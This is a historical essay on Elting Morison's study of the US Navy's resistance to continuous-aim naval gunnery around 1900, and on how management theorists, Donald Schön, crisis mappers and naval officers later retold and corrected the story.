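# How later writers on AI and technology adoption drew on Elting E. Morison

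## What Morison wrote about the gun crew and naval gunnery

Elting E. Morison (1909–1995) was an American historian of technology. He taught for decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and helped found its Program in Science, Technology and Society, according to MIT News' *Professor Elting E. Morison dies at 85*. Outside his field, people mostly know him for one short study of how the US Navy resisted a better way of aiming guns around 1900, and for the anecdote that opens it. Writers on management, military reform and, more recently, artificial intelligence have retold both. Morison (1950) published the study as "A Case Study of Innovation" in the April issue of *Engineering and Science*, a Caltech magazine. Morison (1966) reprinted it in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* under its better-known title, "Gunfire at Sea".

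The reformer in Morison's story, the naval officer William S. Sims, was his father-in-law, and Morison had published a biography of him in 1942. The family's typed copies of Sims's letters survive in the Naval War College Archives' *Dr. Nathaniel M. Sims collection of Sims and Hitchcock family papers*, and one set has handwritten notes that are most likely Morison's. So Morison knew the quarrel from Sims's side. In the essay he quotes Sims's letters freely, but he only paraphrases Sims's chief opponent in Washington and doesn't name him.

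### The gun crew

Morison opens with a story from Britain early in the Second World War. Arms were short, and after the fall of France the British hitched light field guns dating back to the Boer War to trucks for coast defence. Someone thought the crews could fire faster, so a time-and-motion expert watched a crew of five at practice. Parts of the routine puzzled him, and he took slow-motion pictures. They showed that a moment before each shot, two of the men stopped work and came to attention for three seconds, until the gun had fired. The expert showed the pictures to an old artillery colonel, who was also puzzled and asked to see them again. The colonel then realised that the two men were "holding the horses," even though trucks now pulled the guns.

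The gun crew no longer had any horses. Morison says the story, "true or not, and I am told it is true", suggests the pain with which people adjust to changed conditions. He doesn't say who told him, and he names no regiment, expert or colonel. Nothing later in the essay depends on the story. It is also a slightly odd introduction to what follows, because the two men in the gun crew weren't defending their habit, which no one had noticed, whereas the officers in Washington knew what Sims wanted and fought it.

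Morison turned to the Navy partly because a navy is small, ordered and fairly isolated, which in his view made it close to a society under laboratory conditions. His other reason was that a gear or a gunsight stays the same, whereas something like Marxism changes as people fight over it. At seventy-five he still liked "the small case, the clean structure", as he told *Invention & Technology* in the interview *Technology and the Human Dimension*. He also called the gunnery study his first on technology.

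### Aiming from a rolling ship

A ship's roll swings its guns up and down. Before 1898, the sailor who set a gun's elevation and fired it was called the gun pointer. He first estimated the distance to the target, usually about 1,600 yards in the 1890s according to Morison's reprint. He then turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle for that distance, and left it there. Finally, he looked through open sights, much like those on a small rifle, waited for the roll to bring them onto the target, and pressed the firing button.

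This meant that he could fire only as often as the roll allowed. He also had to decide to fire while his sights were still off the target, because there is a short delay between deciding to fire and pressing the button. Each pointer had his own delay and learned to allow for it through long practice. If a ship rolls five degrees in ten seconds, the figure that the Navy's experimenters later used, the sights move half a degree a second on average, or about 42 feet of height at a target 1,600 yards away. A pointer who misjudged his delay by a fifth of a second would then shoot about eight feet too high or too low.

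Some ships had telescope sights by 1898, but crews had lashed them to the barrel, so the eyepiece hit the pointer in the eye when the gun recoiled. Pointers used the sights, if at all, to judge the range before firing. Good shooting was a personal knack, and Morison calls the pointer of those days "an individual artist".

In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British ship *Scylla*, worked out how to keep a gun on target as the ship rolled by watching one of his own men. His crews were scoring badly at target practice on a rough day, except for one pointer who did noticeably better. Scott saw that this man was unconsciously turning his elevating wheel back and forth, which cancelled part of the roll. He reasoned that others could learn to do this deliberately and cancel all of it. He changed the gear ratio of the elevating gear so that a pointer could move the barrel fast enough to follow the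 target through the whole roll. He remounted the telescopes so that the recoil no longer drove them into anyone's eye. He also fitted a small-calibre rifle in the breech and a small target at the muzzle, which a crank moved up and down, so that pointers could practise following and firing every day.

The result was continuous-aim firing, in which the pointer keeps the gun on the target throughout the ship's roll and can fire at any point. His reaction time matters much less because the sights are on the target before, during and after he decides to fire. Within a year the *Scylla* was setting records that drew attention well beyond the British fleet. Scott appears in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Who are those thin men, papa, with old clothes on?* (1909) as the inventor of his training devices, a "loading teacher" and a "dotter".

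The main parts, though, were old. Ships had carried rifled guns with elevating gear for some forty years. An American officer, Bradley Fiske, had put a telescope sight on a ship in 1892 and had sketched the idea of continuous aim. His commanding officer condemned the sight as useless, and Fiske turned to designing a range finder. Morison suggests, "with some reservations", that Fiske as an inventor got his pleasure from the design itself and lacked the sense of social necessity that would have made him fight for it. Scott and Sims, who had not invented the gun, the gear or the telescope, cared about what they could do with them.

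### Sims's reports and Washington's answers

Sims met Scott in 1900 while serving as a junior officer on the China Station. With Scott's help he modified the gear on his own ship, trained his crews for a few months and began to get remarkable scores. Over two years he sent thirteen official reports to Washington. In each he gave the records of Scott's ships and his own, described the mechanisms and training behind them, and explained why standard American equipment needed changes. The elevating gear was often too slow and stiff to follow a target, and the few telescope sights had cross wires so thick that they hid the target.

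Sims sent his reports to the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office that designed and supplied guns and sights, and to the Bureau of Navigation. At first nobody answered. Officers in both bureaus didn't believe the claims, and they filed the reports and forgot them. Cockroaches half ate some of the copies. Sims then made his language shocking so that the reports would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files", and sent copies to other officers in the fleet.

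Once the claims were circulating among the ships, the Chief of the Bureau of Ordnance replied that American equipment was generally as good as British equipment. The trouble must therefore lie with the men, he argued, and training them was the job of the ships' officers. He also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because experiments had shown that five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not produce enough power to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

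The Bureau had run its test on solid ground, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to set a heavy barrel moving, stop it and swing it back again. At sea, by Newton's first law, a balanced barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship turns underneath it. The pointer works the gear to keep the ship from dragging the barrel round with it, so he mainly has to overcome friction and any imbalance in the gun. The Bureau's measurement may have been sound, but the job it tested was different from the pointer's job at sea and much harder.

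Morison finds this "apparent resort to reason" the most instructive part of the affair. The men in Washington had a numerical experiment that supposedly proved nobody could do what Scott's crews and some American crews were already doing. Morison agrees with them that standard British and American equipment differed little. But the Bureau missed that Scott had much better gear on his own two ships, and that American officers could not train their men in the new method until they had similar gear.

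Officers then moved from argument to abuse. In official endorsements on his reports, they told Sims that others were just as loyal and far less difficult. They also called him a crack-brained egotist and a falsifier of evidence. Morison thinks Sims invited some of this by overstating his case. Sims, still a lieutenant, then bypassed his superiors and wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, in November 1901 according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *William Sowden Sims*. Morison says Roosevelt brought him back from China late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice for the remaining six years of the administration. The Navy's biography dates the appointment to February 1902, and historians have since revised larger parts of the story. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023), for example, identifies another officer, Albert P. Niblack, as the first inspector.

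### The figures

Morison gives several numbers for the improvement, and it is tempting to read them as points on one curve.

| When | Result | What kind of figure it is | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898, Spanish-American War | 121 hits from 9,500 shots | Hits per shot, about 1.3 per cent | Battle, at various close ranges |
| 1899 | 2 hits in 25 minutes | Hits per minute of a ship's firing, 0.08 | Five ships, five minutes each, at a lightship hulk 1,600 yards away |
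| Six years later | 15 hits in one minute | Hits per minute for one gunner | A target of 75 by 25 feet at 1,600 yards |
| Over six years | "3000 per cent" | A rise in "accuracy", without a definition | The British and American navies |

Morison's figures can't be converted into one another, because the wartime figure is a share of the shots fired and the two practice figures are rates of hits over time. Morison doesn't give the number of shots in either practice, so nobody can work out a share of hits from them. The later rate is nearly 190 times the earlier one, but this compares one gunner, quite possibly an exceptional one, with the average of five ships. The targets also differed, and both hits in 1899 were on the old vessel's sails. A rise of 3000 per cent, taken literally, is a factor of 31. Applied to the wartime figure, it would mean that about 40 per cent of shots hit, a result Morison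 doesn't report.

Morison asks his readers to take his word for the 3000 per cent figure and concedes that it "doesn't mean much except to suggest a great increase in accuracy". In 1966 he credited it to "one student", whom he did not name. The fifteen hits in one minute are better evidence that something had changed, because half of them fell in a bull's eye 50 inches square, less than a hundredth of the target's area, which is hard to do by luck. But they came from one gunner at practice, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the new gear from that of the daily drill that came with it.

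### Why the Navy resisted

The Navy had turned down a change that made it fight better, and some of the reasons are plain. Sims was an obscure junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticizing equipment to the men who had designed it. The Navy had also just won a war with the old gunnery, so improvement seemed unnecessary, even though few of the 9,500 shots had hit.

Morison thinks the main cause of the resistance was that a navy is a society as well as an armed force, and its members have built their routines, ranks and loyalties around its weapons. In the forty years after the Civil War, American naval officers had already had to absorb electric motors, explosive rifled shells, steel armour and much else. They sensed that a new weapon would mean new social arrangements, and Morison thinks they were right. The gunnery officer had counted for little while the Navy took gunnery lightly, but after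 1903 he became one of the most powerful men on a ship, and the promotion lists soon reflected this. Ship design and fleet tactics changed too. Morison has some sympathy for the resisters. He recalls the joke of the 1920s that officers preferred the battleship to the aircraft carrier because it was a more comfortable home, and he asks what better argument there could be, from one point of view.

Morison summarizes the opponents' motives as honest disbelief, attachment to existing devices, and a wish to preserve the society they belonged to. His evidence is uneven. The Bureau's experiment and its reply to Sims document the disbelief. The attachment to devices is a fair inference, given who had designed the gear. He relies mostly on later events to support the third motive. The rise of the gunnery officer shows that the reform upset the old order, but not that anyone in Washington in 1901 expected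 it to. Morison partly admits this gap when he calls the feeling instinctive and allows that the officers may not have recognized the reasons for it.

Roosevelt broke the deadlock from outside the Navy and above it, and he left behind a bitterness that Morison says no one could conceal or heal. Morison takes Roosevelt's intervention as support for the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan's view that no military service can reform itself. He then asks, uneasily, whether the same is true of any society.

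### Limited identification and the adaptive society

Everyone in the quarrel presumably wanted to defend the country, but in Morison's account each man drew his satisfaction from something smaller, whether a device he had made, a settled way of life, or the act of revolt. Morison calls these loyalties "limited identifications" and thinks they kept the Navy from agreeing on a change that all its members should have wanted.

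Morison also criticizes Sims, his father-in-law, for his tendency to revolt. He grants that the reformers were right to want guns that shot straighter and faster. But Sims had told a friend that he wanted "scalps or nothing", and Morison argues that by fighting in that spirit, the reformers left self-respecting men no way to give in without looking weak or wrong, and so were partly responsible for the delay. His own chronology only partly supports this. Sims was met with silence before he sharpened his tone, and he got an answer only after he had sharpened it and gone around the Bureau to the fleet.

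Morison uses the steel industry to show what people can do without such loyalties. Between 1864 and 1871 ten American companies took up the Bessemer process, which makes steel by blowing air through molten iron. Nine brought over British workmen who already knew the process, while the Cambria Company in Pennsylvania trained local farm boys. For the first few years the companies with British labour did better. But engineers kept refining the process, the British workmen resented each change to the techniques they had mastered, and the farm boys had no craft traditions to protect. By the end of the 1870s Cambria had a commanding lead.

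The Cambria example illustrates well how skill can turn from an advantage into an obstacle, but it is thinly supported. Morison calls it "primitive". He gives no output figures and doesn't consider what else may have differed between Cambria and the other nine, such as plant layout. In the Invention & Technology interview, he strongly emphasized layout when he praised Alexander Holley, the engineer who designed most of the early steel-rail works.

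As a remedy, Morison tentatively suggests that any group, whether a family, a factory or a school, could start by defining its "grand object" and making sure every member knows it. He thinks the farm boys cared about making steel, not about one way of making it. But the Navy already had a grand object in national defence. Officers who fully shared it could still disagree about the factual question of whether five men could keep a six-inch gun on its target, which the Bureau got wrong.

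Morison made a better case for this remedy in a later essay, *Inventing a Modern Navy*, which American Heritage reissued in 2025, thirty years after his death. He writes that American warships of the 1880s and 1890s were a jumble because nobody had agreed on what they were for. Mahan then argued that a navy's task was to command the sea with a fleet. This let designers work out what a battleship had to do, and in 1906 ships with big guns of a single calibre replaced those with mixed batteries. A purpose as specific as Mahan's can settle a question of design, but "national defence" is too broad to do so.

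He also proposes that people identify with the process of adapting itself and become an "adaptive society", one that can make the most of the opportunities at hand, as Scott did with old parts, and accept the best of what is new without losing its continuity or integrity. He says someone else coined the phrase but doesn't name them. Elton Mayo, who studied factory work at Harvard, had used it five years earlier in *The Social Problems of an Industrial Civilization* (1945), where he contrasted it with an "established" society, in which routine training was enough. Morison wants people to have more reverence for the process of living in a society and less attachment to any one product of it, such as bathroom fixtures or a fixed definition of the Constitution. He admits that few societies have managed this, and he doesn't explain how his three examples, the early Roman republic, Italy around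 1500 and Elizabethan England, did it.

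## How writers on management and organizational learning used the story from 1961

Morison's essay appeared in a textbook five years before he published it in a book of his own. Warren Bennis of MIT, with Kenneth Benne and Robert Chin of Boston University, included it under its original title in *The Planning of Change* (1961), a collection of readings in the applied behavioural sciences. Bennis could easily have come across it at MIT, where Morison had come in 1946 to teach humanities in the management school. The essay also suited the book's subject, how to bring about change deliberately with help from psychology and sociology. Morison (1950) had complained that these fields had only recently begun to study how people respond to change.

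Sims is a strange model for planners, though, and his case works better as a warning about what happens when nobody plans. He met Scott by chance, when he was posted to China, antagonized the people whose agreement he needed, and won because a president enjoyed responding to appeals like his.

### In the business schools

By the 1990s, teachers of business strategy were also using the essay. Tushman (1996) included it in *Managing Strategic Innovation and Change*, a student reader of 41 articles, under the heading of technological substitution and just before Arnold Cooper and Clayton Smith's "How Established Firms Respond to Threatening Technologies". Next to that article, the Navy reads as an example of an established firm, and continuous-aim firing as the technology that threatens it.

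Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson placed a different article next to the essay in the second edition of 2004. The contents list at TextbookRush shows the essay under discontinuous innovation and disruptive technology, beside "Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms". In that article, Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower argued that leading makers of disk drives lost their position by investing in what their existing customers wanted, while new firms sold drives that those customers had no use for yet.

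The gunnery case is closer to a puzzle for Christensen's theory of disruption than an example of it. Continuous-aim firing made the Navy's guns better at hitting ships, which is what the Navy already wanted them to do. Christensen called improvements of this sort "sustaining" and thought established firms usually handled them well. A peacetime navy also has no customers who can leave, and it may not learn that its guns are poor until it has to fight someone with better ones.

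Tushman also used the case in *Winning Through Innovation* (1997), a book for managers written with O'Reilly. Its first chapter, *The Tyranny of Success*, draws on Morison's 1966 version. The chapter opens with IBM, General Motors and Sears, which ranked first, fourth and sixth in the Fortune 500 in 1972 and lost a combined $32.4 billion in 1992. It thus groups the gunnery case with firms that succeeded and then declined, whereas Morison treated the Navy's recent victory as only a minor cause of the resistance.

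In slides for a 2002 MIT course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer reduced the case to a chain from Scott to Sims to Roosevelt and a formula: personality, status and determination, plus an innovation, equal adoption. The formula leaves out the opposition, which was Morison's main subject. It also doesn't distinguish between Sims, who had the determination, and Roosevelt, who had the status. Sims persisted for two years without status and received mostly insults.

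*Innovation and organization design*, an executive's notes from a Harvard course with Tushman, draws another moral from the story, that innovation happens in the field and seldom at headquarters. This is a fair but partial reading of Morison. The notes are not in Tushman's own words, and they misname Sims as Edward. They also credit the Royal Navy with a "warrior" culture that welcomed new ideas, in contrast to a more isolationist American navy. Morison's text doesn't support this. In his account, Scott worked on gunnery almost alone in the British service and was savagely critical of the Admiralty, and only his own two ships had the better gear.

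### Donald Schön and the fight to stay the same

Donald Schön (1930–1997) developed the fullest theory of this kind of resistance. He trained as a philosopher, worked as an industrial consultant and ran a technology institute for the US government before moving to MIT in 1968. In 1970 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, which he turned into a book, *Beyond the Stable State* (1971). He started from the idea that people believe central parts of their lives will stay constant, or can be made to, and that technical change was making this belief untenable.

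Schön's term for how institutions respond is dynamic conservatism, "a tendency to fight to remain the same", as infed's profile *Donald Schon (Schön)* quotes it. Schön thought that organizations work to stay where they are and would push back against attempts to move them, whereas people often describe slow organizations as inert, as if they would move once somebody pushed hard enough.

Schön explained why in the second lecture, in a passage that Papers in Systems (2024) reproduced for a discussion group. He said a social system has at least three interlocking elements: its social structure, meaning its roles and lines of authority; its technology; and its "theory", meaning the beliefs that lead the people in it to act as they do. He said this was as true of "the social system of a ship" as of a business or a community. He names neither Sims nor Morison in the passage, and his mention of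 a ship isn't enough to show that he got the idea from them.

But his scheme fits the gunnery case closely. On an American warship in 1900, the technology was an elevating gear built to be set to a range and left there. The theory was that a pointer waits for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. The structure gave the gunnery officer little standing and a bureau in Washington control over the design of sights. Sims asked for a faster gear and a usable telescope. If he got them, the theory would be wrong, and the structure would soon have to change too.

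Morison mostly traced resistance to what individual men were attached to. Schön's scheme can explain the same events while relying much less on attachment. A clerk files an odd report from a distant lieutenant, a bureau chief correctly points out that training is the job of the ships' officers, and an engineer tests the claim on a land-based gun. Each can help stop the reform by doing his normal work, without any love for the old sights. If this is right, a new bureau chief with the same duties and advisers might well have sent Sims the same reply. Morison's account of threatened loyalties, however, better explains the abuse in the official endorsements.

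Schön's remedy was the "learning system", an institution that can keep transforming itself without losing its identity or failing the people who depend on it. This is close to Morison's adaptive society, but Schön said more about how such an institution would be organized. In the usual account of how innovations spread, a fixed centre develops a technique and the periphery copies it. In a learning system, leadership shifts from place to place, the message changes as it travels, and units at the periphery learn from one another as well as from the centre.

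Continuous-aim firing did begin this way, passing from an unnamed gun pointer to Scott, and from Scott to a junior officer in another country's navy, without help from either headquarters. But it spread through the American fleet only after Roosevelt gave Sims a post at the centre. The case therefore supports Schön's view of where new practices originate more than his view of how they spread.

Schön and the organizational theorist Chris Argyris later distinguished two kinds of organizational learning. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects an error while keeping its policies and objectives, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In double-loop learning, it also changes the norms and policies that produced the error. The Bureau of Ordnance gave a single-loop answer to bad shooting when it suggested that the crews needed more training. For a double-loop answer,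 it would have had to ask whether a pointer should fix his gun's elevation before firing.

Schön also said in the first lecture that once new technologies take less than twenty or thirty years to spread, people have to make adjustments within their own lifetimes that one generation used to leave to the next. Belshaw quotes the passage in *TB872*. In the Navy's case, only four years passed between Scott's discovery and Sims's return to Washington, so the officers who had to accept the new gunnery were the same ones who had built careers on the old.

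Schön admitted that there was no adequate theory of how to build a learning system. The education scholar Stewart Ranson, quoted in the infed profile, objected that Schön's idea of government remained paternalistic and left out democratic politics, through which societies argue about what to change. John Vaizey, a professor, attended the recording for the *Spectator* and seems to have left after the first lecture. His article, *Higher Drivel man on Lower Drivel from the BBC* (Vaizey, 1970), is mostly abuse, but he makes one good objection. He says that many people like change, and that Schön had confused protest against something bad with "a neurotic quest for stability".

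This is also a problem for anyone who uses Morison. A writer who has explained why people need to resist a change may not ask whether they are right. Morison himself went through the Bureau's argument and found the physical mistake in it before he speculated about anyone's motives.

### Von Hippel, Meier and crisis maps

Eric von Hippel, an MIT professor, is known for his research on innovations that come from a product's users rather than its manufacturer. Tushman's 1996 reader includes an article he wrote with Cornelius Herstatt on how companies can learn from such "lead users". Morison's essay would naturally appeal to him, since Scott was a captain who altered his own guns.

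Around 2012 von Hippel "instructed" Patrick Meier, who worked on digital maps of wars and disasters, to read Morison's story. Meier wrote about it in iRevolutions' *From Gunfire at Sea to Maps of War*. He calls the unusually accurate gun pointer an example of "positive deviance", which means doing better than one's peers with the same resources, and he calls Scott's combination of gun, gear and telescope a "mashup". He says humanitarian organizations have responded to crisis mapping and crowdsourced information with the same stages that Sims met in Washington, which were silence, reasoned dismissal and name-calling, and he wonders who could play Roosevelt's role.

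Meier doesn't give an example of any of the three stages. If the second, reasoned dismissal, is just what resisters do after they stop being silent, then every critic with an argument becomes further evidence that the innovator is right. Morison could treat the Bureau's argument as a symptom of resistance because ships were already doing what the Bureau called impossible. Crisis maps had no equally simple measure of whether they worked. An aid worker might have had good reason to doubt that anonymous reports were accurate, or to worry about the safety of the people sending them.

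Meier also takes up Morison's remedies, asking how humanitarian groups could attach themselves to processes and a larger purpose instead of particular products. He leaves the question open, much as Morison did.

### The gun crew without the Navy

Most of these writers focused on Sims and made little use of the gun crew, while other people did the opposite. In 1996 Brendan Hoban published a piece of pastoral writing called "Holding the Horses" in *The Furrow*, an Irish religious journal. Three years later James Ausman published "What are those soldiers doing? They're holding the horses!" in the journal *Surgical Neurology*. Neither credits Morison directly. By then the phrase had become shorthand for any routine that continues after the reason for it is gone, and writers could apply it to priests or surgeons without mentioning naval gunnery.

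In Morison's essay, the story only introduces a documented case. Writers who retell it alone rest their whole argument on it, and a reader who meets it without Morison's name cannot easily find out how weak its source is. Ausman's title also reveals the answer, which even the colonel in the original did not see at first.

Mark Thompson departed further from the original in *Time* in 2012, under the headline "Fire the Horse-Holders!" The headline turns a story about a wasted pause into a call for dismissals. Morison's gun crew had no spare men. The two soldiers stopped what they were doing shortly before each shot, so they evidently had other work, and dismissing them would have left three men to do the work of five. Only the three seconds at attention were unnecessary, and Morison doesn't say that the crew fired faster once somebody had explained the pause.

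### Leftover habit and deliberate defence

Writers usually take the gun crew's pause and the Navy's treatment of Sims as two examples of resistance to change, although the soldiers paused out of leftover habit and the officers in Washington were deliberately defending the existing order.

Morison started the confusion himself. Right after the gun-crew story, he writes that people continue old habits to protect themselves "against the shock of change". That is a reasonable guess about the Bureau of Ordnance, but there is no sign that the soldiers were protecting themselves from trucks. Meier adds to the confusion by explaining Washington's opposition with the "fixed structure of our habits", a phrase from the general remarks Morison made before he reached the Navy. Meier even describes the warships' guns as "light artillery", which is what the gun crew had.

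The difference matters because a leftover habit is easy to remove. Someone has to watch the work closely, as the time-and-motion expert did with his camera, and then find a person who knows why the routine began. The colonel was as important as the film because an outsider who sees two men standing still can't tell whether they are keeping clear of the recoil or just standing where soldiers once held the horses. Some puzzling routines have a good reason, but the colonel's answer settled that this one didn't.

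Better observation would not have been enough for Sims. He had sent Washington careful records for two years, and they had made his opponents angrier. Some opponents honestly disbelieved him, and a trial on a ship at sea might have won them over. Others were defending their designs or their place in the service, and overcoming their resistance would have taken something else, such as giving them a part in the new system or having a superior overrule them. Morison's suggestion of a shared purpose might help, but it has limits even among people who share one. The Harvard notes mention that Mahan, who had done more than anyone to define what the American battle fleet was for, opposed the single-calibre battleship in 1906. He was defending an older kind of warfare, and his fear that fighting at long range would sap commanders' courage was an argument that somebody had to answer.

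Some cases fall between a leftover habit and a deliberate defence. Schön thought people kept up their belief in a stable world through "tactics of which we are largely unaware", so someone can defend an order without knowing it. The British steelworkers in Morison's Cambria example began to defend their habits only when engineers kept altering the process. A leftover habit can turn into a deliberate defence in the same way, if someone starts to lose something by its removal. Morison's two soldiers had no reason to object to losing a three-second pause, but they would have had good reason to object if the expert had recommended dismissing the horse-holders.

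## How naval officers and historians used and corrected the story

Naval officers used Morison's case more personally than business schools did, since some were junior officers with ideas who felt that nobody senior was listening. In the spring of 2012 a Navy lieutenant, Ben Kohlmann, started an argument among them with an article called "The Military Needs More Disruptive Thinkers". That June Benjamin Armstrong, the maintenance officer of a helicopter squadron, told the story of Sims at a Navy symposium for junior leaders in Norfolk, Virginia. Armstrong (2012), in *Disruptive Thinkers*, counted more than 230 people in the room and another 200 online.

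### A model for junior officers

Armstrong published his remarks on the blog of the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers. In the first part, *A Junior Officer and a Discovery*, he tells the story much as Morison did, describing Scott's new method and the reports by Sims that officials in Washington filed and forgot. He adds a reason for Sims's interest in gunnery. Sims had joined the *Kentucky*, a new battleship so badly designed that heavy seas could pour into her turrets. He couldn't rebuild her on the China Station, so he looked for something he could improve while aboard.

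In USNI Blog's *Expertise, Voice, Grit, and Listening…A Look at the Possible*, Armstrong drew four lessons for junior officers. He wrote that they should study a problem until they understand why things are as they are, find a way to talk about their idea, be ready to spend two years writing thirteen reports that everyone seems to ignore, and learn to listen as they rise in rank. The last lesson comes from Sims's later career. In Armstrong's account, the British Admiralty refused to let a group of young destroyer captains try escorting merchant ships in convoys during the First World War, and Sims then backed them.

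In his second lesson, Armstrong warns against insubordination and against writing to the President. This is sensible career advice, but it rules out the step that worked for Sims, his letter to Roosevelt. Sims later called the letter "the rankest kind of insubordination", and Armstrong quotes the remark on a slide in *Junior Leader Innovation*. Armstrong instead recommends sending white papers up the chain of command and publishing articles in professional journals. In Morison's account, Sims had already sent his superiors thirteen such papers, and they had answered with a faulty experiment and insults. Armstrong's advice can only work if some senior people in the Navy will respond to a good argument, and Morison's essay gives a junior officer little reason to expect that.

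Other officers have used Sims more loosely. An article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute (2016), defines innovation as initiative and pairs Sims with "A Message to Garcia", a pamphlet that the Navy gives to recruits. The pairing is odd because the pamphlet's hero carries out a difficult order without asking questions, whereas Sims became famous for refusing to accept his superiors' answer.

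Armstrong's book *21st Century Sims* (2015) depends much less on Morison than his talk did. It is mostly Sims's own writing, six pieces from 1906 to 1934, all written after the gunnery quarrel. They include Sims's case against Mahan for the all-big-gun battleship, a 1921 speech on the Navy's conservatism, and a proposal to let admirals throughout the fleet vote on promotions. The book covers the quarrel in Armstrong's introduction and a 1937 memoir by Harry Baldridge, a former subordinate. In *The Most Underrated Military Strategist?* (2015), the political scientist Horowitz discusses each of the six pieces and highly recommends the book, but wishes Armstrong had said at the end which of Sims's lessons matter most today.

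Armstrong later became more doubtful about Sims as a model. In *Smashing Idols*, a conference paper that uses Morison's biography, he points out that Sims's career nearly ended several times and that luck and timing saved it. He doubts that today's officer corps would tolerate such a man. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds Sims up to lieutenants as an example. People remember Sims because he won, and an officer who wrote equally angry reports but had no Roosevelt to read them would probably have left the service and been forgotten.

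### Weapons buying and a thousandfold improvement

Eric Lofgren, who writes about how the US military buys weapons, generalizes from the case in *The process of military innovation*, a 2021 post on Acquisition Talk that reproduces Morison's five summary points. In Morison's summary, the idea arises partly by chance, in a mind ready for it. Other people have already made the parts for other purposes. Someone who cares about results combines them. Others resist the change. Finally, a "superior force" from outside breaks the deadlock. Lofgren says the first three points concern technology and the last two concern changing the institutions around it.

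He then says that "no doubt" the same pattern held for the atomic bomb, ballistic missiles, the Sidewinder missile, the jeep, the P-51 fighter, drones, and the F-16 and F-18. He doesn't examine any of them, and at least one fits badly, since the Navy's own test station at China Lake, California, developed the Sidewinder. The list also includes only weapons that the military adopted. To find out whether good ideas need outside force, one would also have to look at bad ideas that outsiders forced on a service and good ones that a service took up without a fight. Sloane (1991), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy*, offers a parallel of a kind missing from Lofgren's list, in which an aircraft carrier's crew rejected expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement.

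Lofgren also says that continuous-aim firing "literally" improved naval gunnery a thousandfold. If he means the share of shots that hit, this is impossible. American ships hit with about 1.3 per cent of their shots in 1898, so a thousandfold improvement would mean nearly thirteen hits for every shot fired. Armstrong said in his 2012 talk that hit rates rose by "over 1000%" on some ships, which means at least eleven times as many hits. He attributes part of this to the rate of fire, which he says could quadruple. Each shot would then have to be a little under three times as likely to hit, which is believable. Morison's own figure was 3000 per cent, though he warned that it didn't mean much.

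Better numbers appeared in November 1902, when the Marine Review printed a paper on naval tactics by Albert Niblack, an American officer. The paper included that year's results so far from British target practice. Seven ships had fired 867 shots from 82 six-inch guns, with two minutes per gun, and 518 shots had hit. That is almost 60 per cent, or a little over three hits per gun per minute. Niblack put the American share of hits at the battle of Santiago in 1898 at under 4 per cent. An increase from 4 per cent to 60 would be fifteenfold, and from Morison's 1.3 per cent it would be about 47-fold. Morison's 3000 per cent, a factor of 31, lies between the two, though all of these calculations compare Americans in battle with the British at practice.

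Niblack's table also shows how far good shooting had spread. The *Terrible*, which Scott commanded when Sims met him, ranked only fourth of the seven ships in hits per gun per minute, with 2.75 to the *Ocean*'s nearly five. Within four years of Scott's discovery on the *Scylla*, other British captains were outshooting him. Niblack doesn't say whether this took pressure from outside the Royal Navy.

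### The inspector before Sims

Niblack was Inspector of Target Practice before Sims, and Blackley argues that he was a driving force behind the Navy's modernization at the turn of the century, although Sims is the one people remember. In the Naval War College Review (2023), the editors introduced Blackley's article as a study of how differently the two men worked, and of their relations with each other, their superiors and Roosevelt's administration.

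Niblack graduated from the Naval Academy in 1880, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Albert Parker Niblack*. Sims was in the same class, and both men had been naval attachés in Europe and had served in Asia. A biographical note in the Marine Review (1902) dates Niblack's appointment as inspector to 1901 and describes his paper as a result of his experience in the job.

In the paper, which another officer read for him at a meeting of naval architects and engineers, Niblack made several of Sims's complaints without Sims's temper. He had just held the official post for target practice, and nobody seems to have called him a crack-brained egotist for arguing in print that the British were far ahead. He wrote that gunnery had been "almost revolutionized" since 1898, and that guns and methods good enough for the last war would now invite defeat. He asked whether the Navy could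 safely leave the *Kentucky* and her sister ship with such large openings around their guns. Most of all, he wanted the Navy to train its gun crews.

Niblack's paper is good evidence that a reformer could hold office in Washington before Sims arrived, but weaker evidence that Niblack had made much progress with the reform. He took his examples of good shooting from the Royal Navy, and he would probably have mentioned American ships if they had been getting similar scores by then. He was also writing after Sims's reports had circulated for two years, so some of his argument may have come from Sims.

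### Fiske and the telescope sight

Bradley Fiske, whose telescope sight Morison mentions, disputed a 1906 British naval annual that had traced good gunnery to Scott's *Scylla*. In a 1909 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he said that Scott deserved all the praise he had received, but claimed that modern gunnery began on an American ship, the *Yorktown*, off Unalaska in Alaska on 12 September 1892.

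Morison tells this episode as a defeat, in which Fiske's captain condemned the sight and Fiske moved on to something else. Fiske's own account is longer and less gloomy. Before the trials he had shown the sight to William Folger, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, who opposed it at first but changed his mind within half an hour. At the first trial, in early 1892, the shots fell about 400 yards short. Fiske blamed a faulty adjustment, but his captain reported that the sight was of no value on board ship, and the other officers agreed. Fiske wrote to Folger asking for ten more shots, and Folger granted them. In September he fired four shots at a target about twelve feet high and put three holes in it. The Bureau asked where it could buy two more sets, and by 1893 it had put an officer in charge of fitting such sights.

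So in 1892 the Bureau of Ordnance was open-minded, and the resistance came from men at sea. This was the reverse of what Sims met eight years later, and it counts against the idea that the Bureau inherently rejected improvements. By 1896 the Bureau had even designed its own telescope sight, which the U.S. Naval Institute described in its *Proceedings* that July. But the Bureau didn't follow through on Folger's enthusiasm. In 1900 Sims still found few telescope sights in the fleet, and those had cross wires too thick to aim with.

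Fiske's larger claim goes too far. He says he took care to fire only when the cross wires rested on the centre of the target, and his patent describes waiting for the roll to bring them there. That is the old method with a much better sight. Scott had the pointer keep the gun on the target throughout the roll, which Fiske didn't do in 1892. On this point Morison was right to distinguish Fiske, who made the sight, from Scott, who saw how to use it.

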